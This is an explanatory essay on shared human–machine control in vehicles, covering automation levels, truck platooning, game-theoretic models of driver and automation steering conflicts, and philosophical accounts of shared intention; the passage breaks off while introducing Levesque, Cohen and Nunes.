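# Shared Values and Intentions in Systems Controlled by People and Machines Together

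## What does it mean for people and machines to share control?

Many vehicles now have more than one controller, meaning a person or machine that directs a system's behaviour towards its own goal. A car that holds its lane while the driver manages the speed has two controllers. A truck platoon, a line of trucks in radio contact whose followers automatically keep a short distance behind the leader, has several. Operational coordination means fitting together the controllers' immediate actions, such as steering, braking and keeping distance. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers have also asked whether the controllers have compatible goals, follow the same rules and understand what the others can do. Most of that work concerns driving.

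### Three people and a table

Researchers on human–machine cooperation often explain control with the example of carrying a table. A person who carries a small table across a room without dropping it controls its movement. If a second person takes the other end, the two share control, because each influences where the table goes and uses that influence to keep it off the floor and away from the door frame.

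If someone moves a table with a wagon instead of a second person, the wagon bears some of the load, but we wouldn't say that it controls the movement. If a robot takes the wagon's place, senses the room and acts to keep the table from bumping into anything, the person and the robot share control, because the robot works towards some outcomes and away from others. Control is influence strong enough to move a situation towards what the controller prefers, or keep it there. A gust of wind can influence a table, but it doesn't control the table because it has no preferred outcome. For a machine, "prefers" can simply mean that the software compares sensor readings with a target and acts to reduce the difference.

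A third person might carry nothing and call out "turn around" or "you first". If the carriers follow these instructions, the table ends up where the third person wants it, so in a broad sense that person controls the table, much as an officer controls soldiers who obey. Engineers usually keep the phrase "shared control" for physical control, with hands on the same table or steering wheel.

Both usages are defensible, but problems arise when a writer switches between them. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard engineering vocabulary for automated driving, avoids saying that a driver or a system "has control" because the word means different things in law, engineering and ordinary speech. Saying that a driver "does not have control" can also wrongly suggest that no human authority remains. The broad sense is the useful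 one for questions about aims, because the person giving directions may never touch the table and still decide where it goes.

### Layers of control

Suppose the three are taking the table to a bus so they can travel with it to another city. They decided where it was going and why before anyone lifted it. The person calling out directions makes the mid-level decisions, such as when to turn and who goes through the door first. The two carriers make the small corrections that keep the table level.

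The traffic psychologist John Michon divided driving along the same lines in 1985. The strategic layer covers whether, when and where to go, and by which route. The tactical layer covers manoeuvres such as overtaking, changing lanes and choosing a speed. At the operational layer, the driver makes split-second corrections with the wheel and pedals to stay in lane or avoid a sudden obstacle. Decisions on a higher layer constrain those below. Decisions on the lower layers must also be made faster, so two controllers have time to discuss a route but not how to correct a skid.

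Regulators have adopted this division. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a United Nations draft regulation under which an active system performs all the tactical and operational functions of driving. SAE International's definition of the driving task also excludes the strategic layer, because the user determines it. Under these definitions, a car can do all of the driving while a person still decides where it goes. The division is slightly less clear in fleets, where software may choose a delivery van's timing, route and even destination, but for purposes that a dispatcher has set.

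Some of what the carriers say to each other, such as "Warn me before you put it down" and "I can't see my feet, so you lead", is about the cooperation itself and doesn't fit any of the three layers. Researchers on cooperative control therefore add a fourth layer, communication about the cooperation, which runs across the other three and requires its own skill. In *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*, Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues distinguish the know-how to operate something from the know-how to cooperate. The know-how to cooperate has an internal part, building a model of the other agents, and an external part, getting information about them and giving them information in return. A chime that warns the driver that lane keeping is about to switch off belongs on this fourth layer, as does the driver's grip on the wheel, if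 the car can detect it.

### Acting at once and taking turns

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same task at once, while in traded control they take turns. Two people carrying a table together share control of it; if one carried it to the stairs and the other carried it down, they would trade control. The literature doesn't always use the terms this way. For instance, *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) at one point reverses them.

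The same review gives the simplest mathematical form of sharing. Let *u*ₕ be the driver's steering input and *u*ₒ the machine's. The vehicle receives a weighted blend of the two:

*u*ₛ = λ*u*ₕ + (1 − λ)*u*ₒ, with λ between 0 and 1.

The driver steers alone at λ = 1, and the machine steers alone at λ = 0. At values in between, both influence the steering. λ may stay fixed or change from moment to moment, for instance when the driver seems to need help. In haptic shared control, a different arrangement, the driver and machine push on the same physical wheel, so the driver feels the machine's push and can yield to it or resist.

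The formula can also blend two safe actions into an unsafe one. Suppose there is a box in the middle of the road. The driver steers ten degrees to the left to avoid it, the machine steers ten degrees to the right, and λ is one half. The blended steering angle is zero, so the car drives straight into the box, although either manoeuvre alone would have avoided it. The driver and the machine needed to agree at the tactical layer on which side to pass before their steering was combined at the operational layer.

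Traded control avoids that confusion but creates another problem. People are poor at supervising a machine for long stretches, and a driver who has been out of the task needs time to come back to it. Most of that time goes into working out what is happening on the road, and less into moving hands and feet back to the controls. Designers can also combine shared and traded control. One experimental scheme, which takes its names from horse riding, has a "tight rein" mode in which the driver contributes about 80 per cent of the control and the machine 20, a "loose rein" mode that reverses the shares, and a "secured rein" mode in which the machine does everything. The driver and the machine share control within the first two modes and trade it when the mode changes. The mixture may also differ by layer, so that a driver can share the steering with a machine that has temporarily taken over the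 choice of route.

### Who steers, who watches, and where

An automated driving system, broadly defined, is the hardware and software that perform some or all of the driving task. SAE International uses the term only for the upper three of its six levels of automation, but the six levels together cover the whole range. We use the levels here to answer three questions.

| Level | Who steers and manages speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system cannot continue |
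|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person who stands ready |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a typical driver could drive | System | System |

The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the machine steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout and correct the machine's mistakes. At Level 3, the machine also monitors the road, and the person may look away but must respond when it signals them to take over. Levels describe features rather than whole cars, so one car may offer Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 in a car park.

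The levels of driving automation describe the roles a manufacturer intended, not what people do. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still, by definition, the person who is ready to take over, and a Level 1 driver who ignores the road is still the driver. A car's level can therefore be clear even when neither the driver nor the software is monitoring the road, because the driver is relying on the software and the software is designed to rely on the driver.

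Levels 1 to 4 also apply only within an operational design domain, the conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to work. The domain may specify types of road, speeds, weather, daylight or a fenced-off area. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because their domain is just a fixed, enclosed course with nothing else on it. SAE International gives the example of a truck that may drive only by day and only along a set route between a seaport and a distribution centre 30 miles away. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the UN draft, lists what a manufacturer would have to describe: geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum approved the first global regulations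 of this kind in June 2026.

Drivers can find it hard to tell where a feature's domain ends. Another of SAE International's examples is a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane markings. It can handle a short stretch of faded paint by using, for example, a digital map or the vehicle ahead, but on a longer stretch it prompts the driver to take over. Features at Levels 3 and 4 check the limits of their own domain. At Levels 1 and 2 SAE International assumes no such check, and much then depends on whether the driver knows the limits.

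### From values to the brake pedal

Layers and levels describe who does what but not why, so we need other terms to describe the reasons. Suppose a woman is driving home at dusk with a Level 2 system switched on, and she comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road.

The driver cares about the safety of other people on the road. Their safety is one of her values, meaning something she thinks is worth protecting or promoting. She also follows the norm that drivers should leave cyclists plenty of room. A norm is a formal or informal rule about how people ought to act, which others may expect them to follow. Some countries set the passing distance by law and others leave it to courtesy, but cyclists rely on it in both cases.

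Suppose a driver plans to take the river road and be home for supper. A plan arranges actions over time and keeps them consistent with one another. The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out that people tend not to reconsider their plans, which is much of what makes plans useful. Having settled on the river road, the driver does not reconsider her route at every junction. Plans are made of intentions, and an intention is a commitment to do something. She intends to pass the cyclist after the bridge, where the road widens. Philosophers call this a distal intention because it concerns a future action. Her intention to brake now is a proximal intention.

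Competence is the knowledge and ability that a controller needs for its role. The driver's competence includes judging the cyclist's speed and the width of the gap. It also includes knowing that her car may follow the middle of the lane without making room for a bicycle, and how to take the wheel back smoothly. A very good driver of older cars might be able to judge the speed and the gap but not know how the car steers itself or how to take over from it.

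Values, norms, plans and intentions are all reasons, meaning that they motivate and explain actions. Competence lets a driver act on her reasons but is not itself a reason. If her car slows down, we can correctly explain this by her intention to brake, her plan to wait for the bridge, the norm of giving cyclists room, or the value of people's safety. Philosophers call this the accordion effect, because the explanation of a single action can stretch to include more and more.

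The philosophers Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio rank human reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does. They developed the scale for the theory of meaningful human control, under which people control a system only if it follows the relevant human reasons and a competent person is answerable for it. In driving, the intention to brake is closest to the action, and the driver typically holds it. Next come plans, which may belong to the driver, a passenger or the dispatcher of a delivery van. Norms are more distant. Governments hold some of them and express them in law, while road users maintain the rest by expecting one another to follow them. Values are the most distant, and a whole society may share them.

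Distance on this scale combines time with complexity. A distant reason usually forms earlier and affects the action only through nearer, simpler ones. For example, a driver carries out a plan to get home through particular turns and touches on the brake. A reason's position depends only on its order relative to other reasons, so someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars has a proximal intention even though the wheels respond some 14 minutes later. The scale is continuous, and the boundaries between its classes are there for convenience. The order does not determine which reason should take priority when two conflict.

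Michon's layers fit onto the near end of the scale, with operational corrections matching proximal intentions and strategic choices matching plans. But his layers describe the work of one driver, while the scale includes people who are nowhere near the car. It also covers people who have a plan but don't control the actions that carry it out, a common situation that automation makes more common. A train passenger, for example, plans to arrive by nine but has no intentions about braking. Someone in a highly automated car is in much the same position, with distant reasons of their own and a machine performing the actions meant to serve them.

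Suppose the woman on the river road lets her car steer past the cyclist. The system holds the middle of the lane exactly, her small steering movements match the machine's, and the car passes with half a metre to spare. The operational coordination is faultless. But she follows a rule about giving cyclists room that nobody built into the machine, and she had assumed that the car would move over. Altendorf and colleagues hold that joint decisions by driver and automation rely on common goals and norms. They also accept that the two partners' underlying value systems may differ, and propose arbitration, a fast negotiation between the two, for when this happens. They offer this as part of a design framework, so we still need to examine the more general claim that controllers whose actions fit together may also need compatible aims, common norms and matched competencies.

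## Why can well-coordinated controllers still fail?

Controllers can coordinate their movements well and still fail. Trucks in a platoon brake almost in the same instant, which no line of human drivers can manage. Yet researchers at Delft University of Technology devised a hypothetical case in which a platoon goes wrong with every truck in working order.

### How a truck platoon works

A driver who wants to join a platoon drives up behind the last truck and sends a request by radio. If the lead driver accepts, the automated system takes over the newcomer's steering and speed and closes the gap to the truck in front. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) gives a gap of 0.3 seconds, which is less than seven metres at 80 km/h. The newcomer can then let go of the wheel and pedals but still has to monitor his truck.

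Trucks can drive this close together because the leader transmits its speed and acceleration, so the followers' computers can respond with almost no delay, without waiting to detect the truck ahead slowing down. *A Novel Path Planning Algorithm for Truck Platooning Using V2V Communication* describes a common arrangement, in which an experienced driver steers the first truck by hand and the followers use radar and cameras as well as the radio link. A line of large trucks can easily reach 100 metres, so platoons usually have only three or four trucks, out of concern for surrounding traffic. The main benefit is saving fuel, because trucks that drive close together meet less air resistance. *Connected Vehicles*, a review of the technology, puts the expected saving at up to 15 per cent.

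Joining a platoon also changes who controls the truck. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021), in *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons*, place the systems then on the road at Levels 1 and 2, so every driver must keep watching. Yet the lead truck's movements determine those of the trucks behind it, and the following drivers have little or no operational control. The truck ahead also blocks nearly all of their view of the road. With a gap of 0.3 seconds, a following driver can't react to a sudden hazard in time, and needs far longer than that to get a full picture of the traffic.

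By 2026, some companies had removed the drivers from the following trucks. The Chinese company Pony.ai has permits to run platoons on two expressways in the Beijing–Tianjin area with a safety operator in the lead truck and nobody in the trucks behind, according to its announcement in AAP's *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*. It has also developed a "1+4" convoy with the manufacturer SANY, in which one person drives and four trucks follow. The trade outlet Trans.info describes the human leader as a way to use driverless technology within current laws. In AAP's *Pony.ai Announces Gen-4 Autonomous Truck Lineup*, the company projects from its own trials that such convoys will cut the cost of freight per kilometre by 29 per cent. Wider use in China still depends on safety tests and official approval, according to Pakistan Times' *China Tests AI-Powered Truck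 Convoys With One Driver Leading Multiple Vehicles*.

Recent American trials of truck platooning have kept someone in every cab. Truck News' *Kratos completes cross-country autonomous platooning deployment* reports that the defence company Kratos sent two trucks carrying racing equipment from Charlotte to San Diego, with a driver in the first and a safety rider in the second. Ohio and Indiana put two platooning trucks on Interstate 70 in April 2025, and Land Line's *More automated trucks hit I-70* (2026) says professional drivers were at the wheel.

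Other companies' self-driving trucks don't follow a leader, so they can't follow one to the wrong place. Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* reports Aurora's count of more than 500,000 driverless miles by such trucks. FreightWaves' *Volvo Autonomous Solutions to remove safety drivers in Q1 2027* describes Volvo's plan to remove the safety drivers from its self-driving trucks on American highways in early 2027.

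### The exit for Rotterdam

In the fictional case, a driver named John leads a highly automated truck platoon from Eindhoven to Europort, part of the port of Rotterdam. He has had bad experiences with the exit that the road signs recommend, so he plans to take the next one, but he tells nobody for fear of losing face. When the platoon passes the signposted exit, a few of the following drivers notice, grab the steering wheel and turn off in time. The others notice nothing and follow John, and their trucks end up stuck in a provincial town. The head of the company, Mr Bos, tells the drivers he isn't paying them to sleep and fires everyone who failed to reach Europort on time.

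The trucks' movements were coordinated throughout. The followers kept their distance and stayed in lane, and when a driver turned the wheel, his truck went where he steered it. The drivers even had the same destination, since John also had a cargo to deliver to Europort, but they disagreed about the route without knowing it.

Mr Bos reasons that every driver had a working steering wheel and only had to turn it. In his view, anyone who can steer a truck controls it and must answer for where it goes. Calvert and colleagues find this too simple because it makes the drivers who followed as culpable as the man who led them astray, and because it ignores how hard it is to stay alert while following another truck. They instead judge the case by the theory of meaningful human control. Its first condition, tracking, is that the system follows the relevant human reasons. The second, tracing, requires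 at least one person who understands what the system can do and can understand that others may hold him or her morally responsible for what it does.

John met both conditions. The platoon responded to his intention to drive on and to his plan to avoid the exit. He also knew that his truck set the route for the others and that people would hold him responsible for the choice. So he was in control of the platoon, although his plan was bad.

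The drivers who stayed in line had their own good reasons to take the signposted exit, but their trucks responded to John's reasons. The designers had built the platoon so that only the leader sets the route, so this was not a malfunction. Each truck could respond to its driver's proximal intentions, because it would have obeyed his hands on the controls, but it could not respond to his plan. Calvert and colleagues conclude that these drivers may not be fully responsible for where they went, insofar as responsibility requires control.

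The drivers who turned off in time reached Rotterdam as they had intended, but Calvert and colleagues attribute this to luck rather than control. These drivers' trucks were comparable to those of the drivers who missed the exit and had the same default, so they too would have continued past it if their drivers had failed to grab the wheel at the right moment. A truck that responds to its driver on one occasion may not reliably carry out the driver's plan.

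A driver in a conventional truck can also miss his exit, but only through a lapse such as daydreaming, because he steers all the time and can see the road. We therefore don't call the drivers who take the exit lucky. In the platoon, the driver has let go of the wheel and is looking at the back of a trailer, and his truck follows another man's route unless he intervenes. To carry out his own plan, he had to catch a deviation that nobody had announced. We might call it vigilance rather than luck when he succeeds, but a company that needs all its trucks at the harbour can't count on it.

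Calvert and colleagues think that the drivers behind John might have kept their trucks from following him, as far as the design allowed, if they had known his plan. They recommend building trucks that respond to their own drivers' plans. The problem is more pressing in a 1+4 convoy, where nobody sits in the following cabs to notice a missed exit. All four trucks would follow John to the provincial town unless a dispatcher could see what was happening or had given them their own route.

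A truck can at least leave its platoon when there is a disagreement, but a driver and a machine that steer the same car can't separate.

### Two controllers and one obstacle

A small mathematical game can show what happens to them. Suppose that a car approaches an obstacle and that the driver and the machine can both steer. Let *x* be the car's sideways position when it gets there. The obstacle is at 0, and there is a way past it on either side, at +1 and at −1. The position is the sum of the driver's effort and the machine's effort:

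*x* = *u*ₕ + *u*ₐ

Real steering is more complicated, but engineers sometimes add the two inputs this way. In *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025) do so for a car's acceleration.

Each controller has a target, *t*ₕ for the driver and *t*ₐ for the machine, and each chooses its effort so as to make its own cost as small as possible:

driver's cost = (*x* − *t*ₕ)² + λₕ*u*ₕ²

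machine's cost = (*x* − *t*ₐ)² + λₐ*u*ₐ²

The first term grows with the car's distance from the controller's target. The second grows with the controller's effort, and λ sets how heavily that effort counts. (In the previous section's blending formula, λ instead stood for the driver's share of control.) A controller with a small λ steers hard to reach its target, while one with a large λ steers less and leaves the car further from it.

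To find the driver's best effort, we hold the machine's effort fixed and differentiate the driver's cost with respect to *u*ₕ. The result is 2(*x* − *t*ₕ) + 2λₕ*u*ₕ. The cost is lowest where this equals zero, and the same reasoning applies to the machine, so

*u*ₕ = (*t*ₕ − *x*)/λₕ and *u*ₐ = (*t*ₐ − *x*)/λₐ

The two efforts must add up to *x*. If we add the two equations and solve for *x*, we get

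*x* = (*t*ₕ/λₕ + *t*ₐ/λₐ) / (1 + 1/λₕ + 1/λₐ)

At this position neither controller can lower its own cost by changing its own effort. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

If λ is 0.1 and both controllers aim for +1, *x* is 20/21, or about 0.95, and the car passes the obstacle. Each controller contributes an equal effort of 0.48. If the machine's target changes to −1 and nothing else changes, the driver steers with an effort of +10 and the machine with an effort of −10. These efforts cancel out, so *x* is 0 and the car hits the obstacle.

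Each controller's effort reaches 10, even though the target is only one unit away, because each responds to the other. If the machine does nothing at first, the driver's best effort is 0.91. The machine's best reply is −1.74, because it has to undo the driver's steering as well as reach its own target. The driver's best reply to that is 2.49, the machine's is −3.17, and the efforts keep growing until they reach +10 and −10.

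By then neither can safely stop alone. If the driver let go while the machine kept steering with an effort of −10, the car would end up at −10, far off the road. Each has a cost of 11 at the equilibrium, and both would have done better if one had given way from the start. If the driver never steered and the machine took this into account, the car would pass on the machine's side, and the costs would be 3.6 for the driver and 0.09 for the machine.

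Ignoring each other wouldn't help the controllers. If each steered as though it were alone, their efforts would be only +0.91 and −0.91, but the car would still go straight into the obstacle. They would also do worse when they agreed. If both aimed for +1 and ignored each other, they would send the car to 1.82, nearly twice as far as either intended. Taking account of each other's steering is therefore useful when controllers have the same target, but when their targets are opposed, it only makes them steer eleven times as hard without preventing the collision.

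A designer could try to resolve this by making the machine yield more easily. If we raise the machine's λ to 1 and leave the driver's at 0.1, *x* becomes 0.75. The driver's effort is +2.5, the machine's is −1.75, and the car passes on the driver's side. If we swap the two values of λ, the car passes on the machine's side, at *x* = −0.75. This division of authority determines which controller prevails, but neither λ contains any information about which side is safe. If there is a cyclist on the driver's side, the first setting sends the car towards the cyclist.

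Engineers often try to divide control according to how safe the situation is. Wang and colleagues describe a scheme by Jiang and Astolfi that lets the human act freely in safe situations, gives the machine control in dangerous ones, and shares control in between. This is better than a fixed division, but somebody has to define "dangerous" in advance. If a driver swerves around something that the sensors have missed, the software may classify the swerve as dangerous and take control.

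Other designers limit how much the machine intervenes. Wu and colleagues built a "minimal intervention" controller with a penalty on the machine's own effort, which works much like a large λₐ. In simulated lane changes, it used less automated effort than their standard version and gave a more comfortable ride, but traffic was somewhat less stable and moved less efficiently. A machine that defers to the driver is less able to correct him when he is wrong or clumsy.

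### Do drivers and machines really steer against each other?

In *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver’s Steering Interaction*, Na and Cole simulate a much more detailed game of this kind. A car is travelling at 72 km/h when an obstacle suddenly appears, such as a pedestrian running into the road. The car has active front steering, which adds its own angle to the one the driver sets. The machine starts a lane change to the left, and the driver steers to the right. As in the small game, each controller weighs its distance from its target against its steering effort. But the targets are whole paths, the controllers plan two seconds ahead, and the simulated car has the mass and tyre properties of a real one.

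Na and Cole compare four assumptions about what the controllers take into account. In the first, each ignores the other's steering. In the second, each allows for the other's steering, which leads to a Nash equilibrium. In the third, the driver also knows the machine's response rule and uses it to plan. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the driver as leader. In the fourth, the two cooperate, and each tries to minimise the sum of both path errors. The table shows the results when the driver and the machine give equal weight to their paths, next to the corresponding results in the small game.

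| Assumption | Car's path in Na and Cole's simulation | Result in the small game |
|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the other | Straight on | *x* = 0, efforts +0.91 and −0.91 |
| Each allows for the other's steering | Straight on, with larger steering angles | *x* = 0, efforts +10 and −10 |
| The driver foresees the machine's response | Closer to the machine's path | *x* = −0.76, efforts +1.60 and −2.37 |
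| Each minimises both path errors | Straight on, with no steering | *x* = 0, no effort |

When the driver knows more, the car ends up farther from the path he wants. In the small game, the machine cancels ten elevenths of any steering he adds. A driver who foresees this saves his effort and lets the car go most of the way to the machine's side. The value of his cost function is then 3.4 instead of 11, and the car misses the obstacle. In the detailed simulation, a driver in this position has to put more weight on his path than the machine puts on its own to keep the car in the middle.

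The cooperative result is the most troubling, because the car drives at the pedestrian without either controller turning the wheel. The midpoint between two opposite targets minimizes the sum of the squared distances to them, and the pedestrian is at that midpoint. Neither cost function includes a penalty for hitting anyone. Any sensible designer of a real car would add one, and the midpoint would then no longer be the best compromise. But the controllers would have to choose a side, and they disagree about which one.

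We can't learn from these simulations how often such conflicts happen on the road. When the targets mirror each other and the weights are equal, the car goes straight on by symmetry. When Na and Cole gave the driver's path more weight, the car moved towards his side, though he had to steer harder. The simulations do show that a conflict can arise without hostility on either side. Ma and Peng had earlier modelled the driver as trying to obstruct the car's stability controller, in order to find the worst case. In Na and Cole's simulations, the driver and the machine both try to avoid the pedestrian, but by different paths.

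Some evidence suggests that real drivers behave like this. Na and Cole cite a driving-simulator experiment by Katzourakis and colleagues in which drivers steered against the car when it intervened. Na and Cole (2021), in *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior*, then measured how six drivers responded to automated steering in a simulator. They fitted the Nash model to the steering-wheel angles. The model followed the trend of the drivers' steering and of the car's sideways movement, and it did better than the classic model of driver steering. This suggests that the drivers allowed for the machine's steering while still pursuing their own path.

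The experiment used six drivers in a simulator that doesn't move, which is limited evidence for a theory of driving. The researchers also estimated the model's weights from the drivers' own steering, which makes a good fit easier to get. A driver who feels the car going the wrong way and simply turns the wheel harder might produce a similar curve, so the result doesn't show that drivers work out an equilibrium in their heads.

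Na and Cole (2022) ran a further experimental test of a Nash-based model in *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model*, and other groups have since extended the approach. *A game-theoretic driver steering model with individual risk perception field generation* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds differences in how drivers perceive risk. This is useful because two drivers who see the same pedestrian may want to pass at different distances. Most of this work assumes that the driver and the machine have separate aims. Six of the seven driver–machine games listed by Wang and colleagues are purely noncooperative, meaning that each controller minimises only its own cost function.

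### Would it be enough to communicate?

Someone might object that none of this shows a need for common aims, because the controllers only failed to communicate. John kept his plan to himself. The driver and the machine didn't tell each other which way they would steer. On this view, we need better displays and radio messages, and the controllers can keep whatever aims they have.

For John's platoon, the objection is largely right. If he had announced that he was taking the next exit, each follower could have either agreed to the detour or left the platoon. The trucks were in radio contact the whole time but exchanged only speed and braking data, when they could have exchanged more. *Design, Development, and Evaluation of 5G-Enabled Vehicular Services* lists "driving intention data" among the information that a platoon leader continuously shares with its followers. John's fear of losing face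 is harder to fix, but the platoon could transmit the planned route automatically.

A signal is also enough when the driver and the machine only need to miss the obstacle and neither prefers a side. There are then two good outcomes, with both targets at +1 or both at −1, and the only danger is that the two controllers pick different sides. The machine could tug the steering wheel to show the driver which side it has picked, as Na and Cole suggest. A standing rule, such as always passing on the right, would also work. In the small game, each controller's cost would fall from 11 to about 0.02. The controllers share an aim in this case, and each only needs to know how the other will pursue it.

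Information can also end a disagreement about facts. If the machine is aiming left only because its sensors have missed a cyclist there, its target will change once it receives that information. Wang and colleagues warn that a wrong estimate of the traffic situation or of the driver's intentions may prevent the driver and the machine from cooperating. Better sensors and clearer signals would reduce both kinds of error, but there may be little time to exchange information. Na and Cole's controllers look two seconds ahead, which is 40 metres of road at 72 km/h.

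But some disagreements remain when both controllers have all the facts. Suppose that the driver refuses to pass on the left because he would have to cross into the oncoming lane, and the manufacturer has programmed the machine never to pass on the right because it would have to drive over a cycle path. The dashboard could show the machine's target and the reason for it, and the driver could tell the machine his own, but neither target would change and the car would still go straight on. We calculated the equilibrium at *x* = 0 by assuming that each controller's effort is the best response to the other's, and this remains true if each knows the other's target and the weight it puts on avoiding effort. In Na and Cole's Nash model, too, each controller uses the other's target path to work out its own steering.

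Information can make a difference in such a conflict. The Stackelberg result shows that a driver who can predict the machine's response may give way, so that the car misses the obstacle. But he gives way because the machine would cancel his steering, not because he has learned that the left is safe. If there is a car in the oncoming lane, he avoids the obstacle but hits that car.

Everyone in these examples wants to avoid a crash, but people who agree about safety can disagree about what it requires, so their aims can still conflict. The woman in the previous section wants to give a cyclist more room, while her car holds the middle of the lane. She and the car's designers both care about the cyclist's safety. Let her target be 1 and the machine's target be 0, with λ at 0.1 for both. The car then moves over by 0.48, less than half as far as she wants, while she steers with an effort of 5.2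 and the machine steers back with an effort of 4.8. If she had known beforehand that the car would stay in the middle of the lane, she could have switched the system off, but knowing the machine's target doesn't give the cyclist any more room as long as they both steer.

To get out of this, at least one of the two has to change its target. The controllers in the game can't, because they choose only how hard to steer.

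## What does it take to share an intention, and can a machine do it?

The driver and the machine in that game allow for each other's steering but still pull in opposite directions. Pedestrians on a crowded pavement also allow for each other, adjusting their pace to avoid colliding, but nobody would say they are walking together. Since the late 1980s, philosophers have debated what distinguishes people walking together from such a crowd. The usual answer is a shared intention, but philosophers disagree about what that involves.

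### Plans that mesh

*A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) explains shared intentions in terms of the ordinary plans of individuals. Most plans start incomplete. A woman who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month may not know how she will get from the airport to the house, but the plan already guides her. She has to find a ticket, she can't go to Paris on the same days, and she won't reconsider the trip unless she learns something new. If she kept the plan but never looked for a ticket, Bratman would call her irrational.

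Now suppose two people are going to Boston. On Bratman's account they share an intention to travel together if:

1. each intends that the two of them travel to Boston together;
2. each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention;
3. each intends that their sub-plans mesh and that they respond to each other in ways that keep the trip going;
4. each keeps this intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal;
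5. all of this is out in the open between them.

In the first condition, "travel together" can just mean being on the same plane, which avoids circularity. The second condition rules out throwing the other person into the boot of a car. In a set of lecture slides, Bratman calls this the "mafia sense" of going somewhere together. Sub-plans mesh when both can be carried out. If two people are painting a house and one wants cheap paint while the other wants paint from a particular shop, they can buy cheap paint at that shop. If one wants a red house and the other a blue one, their plans don't mesh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* points out that Bratman requires only that people intend their sub-plans to mesh, so two people could share an intention even if their sub-plans completely fail to mesh.

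The fourth condition answers the objection that I can't intend that *we* do something, because I don't control what you do. Bratman replies that if I can rely on you to continue as long as I do, I can be confident that my intention will lead to both of us going. That reliance may rest on a promise, or on the fact that neither of us would enjoy the trip alone.

The two travellers may have different reasons for going. Bratman also offers his conditions as sufficient, not necessary, and allows that other psychological mechanisms could play the same role.

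### A commitment nobody can drop alone

In *Walking Together*, Gilbert (1990) argues that matching goals are not enough for a shared intention. In her example, Jack and Sue are walking side by side, each wants this to continue, and each knows that the other does. If Jack draws ahead, Sue can think him foolish for acting against his own wishes, but she has no right to complain. If they are instead out on a walk together, she is entitled to rebuke him, and both know it. Gilbert doesn't think this entitlement is a moral one or that it comes from self-interest.

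Gilbert's explanation is joint commitment. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), she holds that two people have a collective goal if they are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", which roughly means acting as a single person with that goal would act. They enter the commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it, and neither is bound until both are. Gilbert distinguishes this from an exchange of promises, where each person makes a separate commitment. Because the two make the commitment together, neither can cancel it alone. If José is walking to the bank with Marta and announces that he is going home, he is at fault for not getting her agreement first.

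There are exceptions. If Patty meets Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk together on the understanding that they will do so for as long as it suits them both, she may stop when she likes. Someone who becomes unable to go on can also just say so.

A collective goal doesn't require matching personal goals. On their walk to the bank, Marta might plan to start a quarrel halfway so that they give up, while José plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert holds that they are still committed to getting there, and that this commitment gives each of them a reason to keep walking.

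Bratman accepts that people who act together often have obligations to each other, but he doesn't think these obligations explain how people act together. Two admirers of Ayn Rand who insist they owe each other nothing could still play in a string quartet, because their intentions interlock and they are skilled musicians. If one of them knowingly undermined the performance while still intending that the group perform, Bratman would call him irrational, but whether he had wronged the others is a separate question.

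### One lane change, two verdicts

Bratman and Gilbert discuss people, but we can apply both accounts to a car. A driver on a motorway needs to move one lane to the right before her exit. She taps the indicator, and her Level 2 system waits for a gap and steers across. We will assume for now that a target stored in the software counts as an intention.

To meet Bratman's conditions, the system must move because she has asked it to, not merely because it has found a gap. Its plan to wait for a long enough gap must be compatible with her plan to move across before the exit. It should keep looking for a gap for as long as she wants to move, and stop when she no longer does. She needs a display that shows when the car is about to move, and the car needs to detect whether she is resisting.

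If the driver changes her mind halfway through the lane change and steers back, then on Bratman's account her intention ends, the system's ends with it, and she hasn't wronged the system. On Gilbert's account, if the system were a party to a joint commitment, she would normally need its agreement before returning to her own lane. No sensible manufacturer would build a car that required this. We could avoid this result by treating the driver like Patty, who is free to stop when she likes, but that freedom would have to be part of the arrangement from the start.

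The two accounts differ less when the system stops halfway because it can't detect the lane markings. Under Gilbert's exception for incapacity, the system doesn't need permission to stop but should tell the driver that it can't continue. For Bratman, the reason to warn her comes from the intention itself. Someone who intends that we do something has a reason to help the other person with their part, and this driver needs a warning to finish the manoeuvre by hand.

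Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts disagree again if her husband wants to take the exit and she agrees while secretly hoping that no gap will open. She doesn't intend that they take it, so on Bratman's account the couple don't share an intention to do so. On Gilbert's account they have a collective goal, because she openly expressed her readiness. The car can't distinguish this case from wholehearted agreement, because it detects her tap on the indicator but not her hopes.

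### The duty to tell the others

Computer scientists have tried to define joint action precisely enough for machines to take part in it. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) say that "his" means "its" when the agent is a robot. In their example, two cars travel in a convoy, with A leading B until B knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this.

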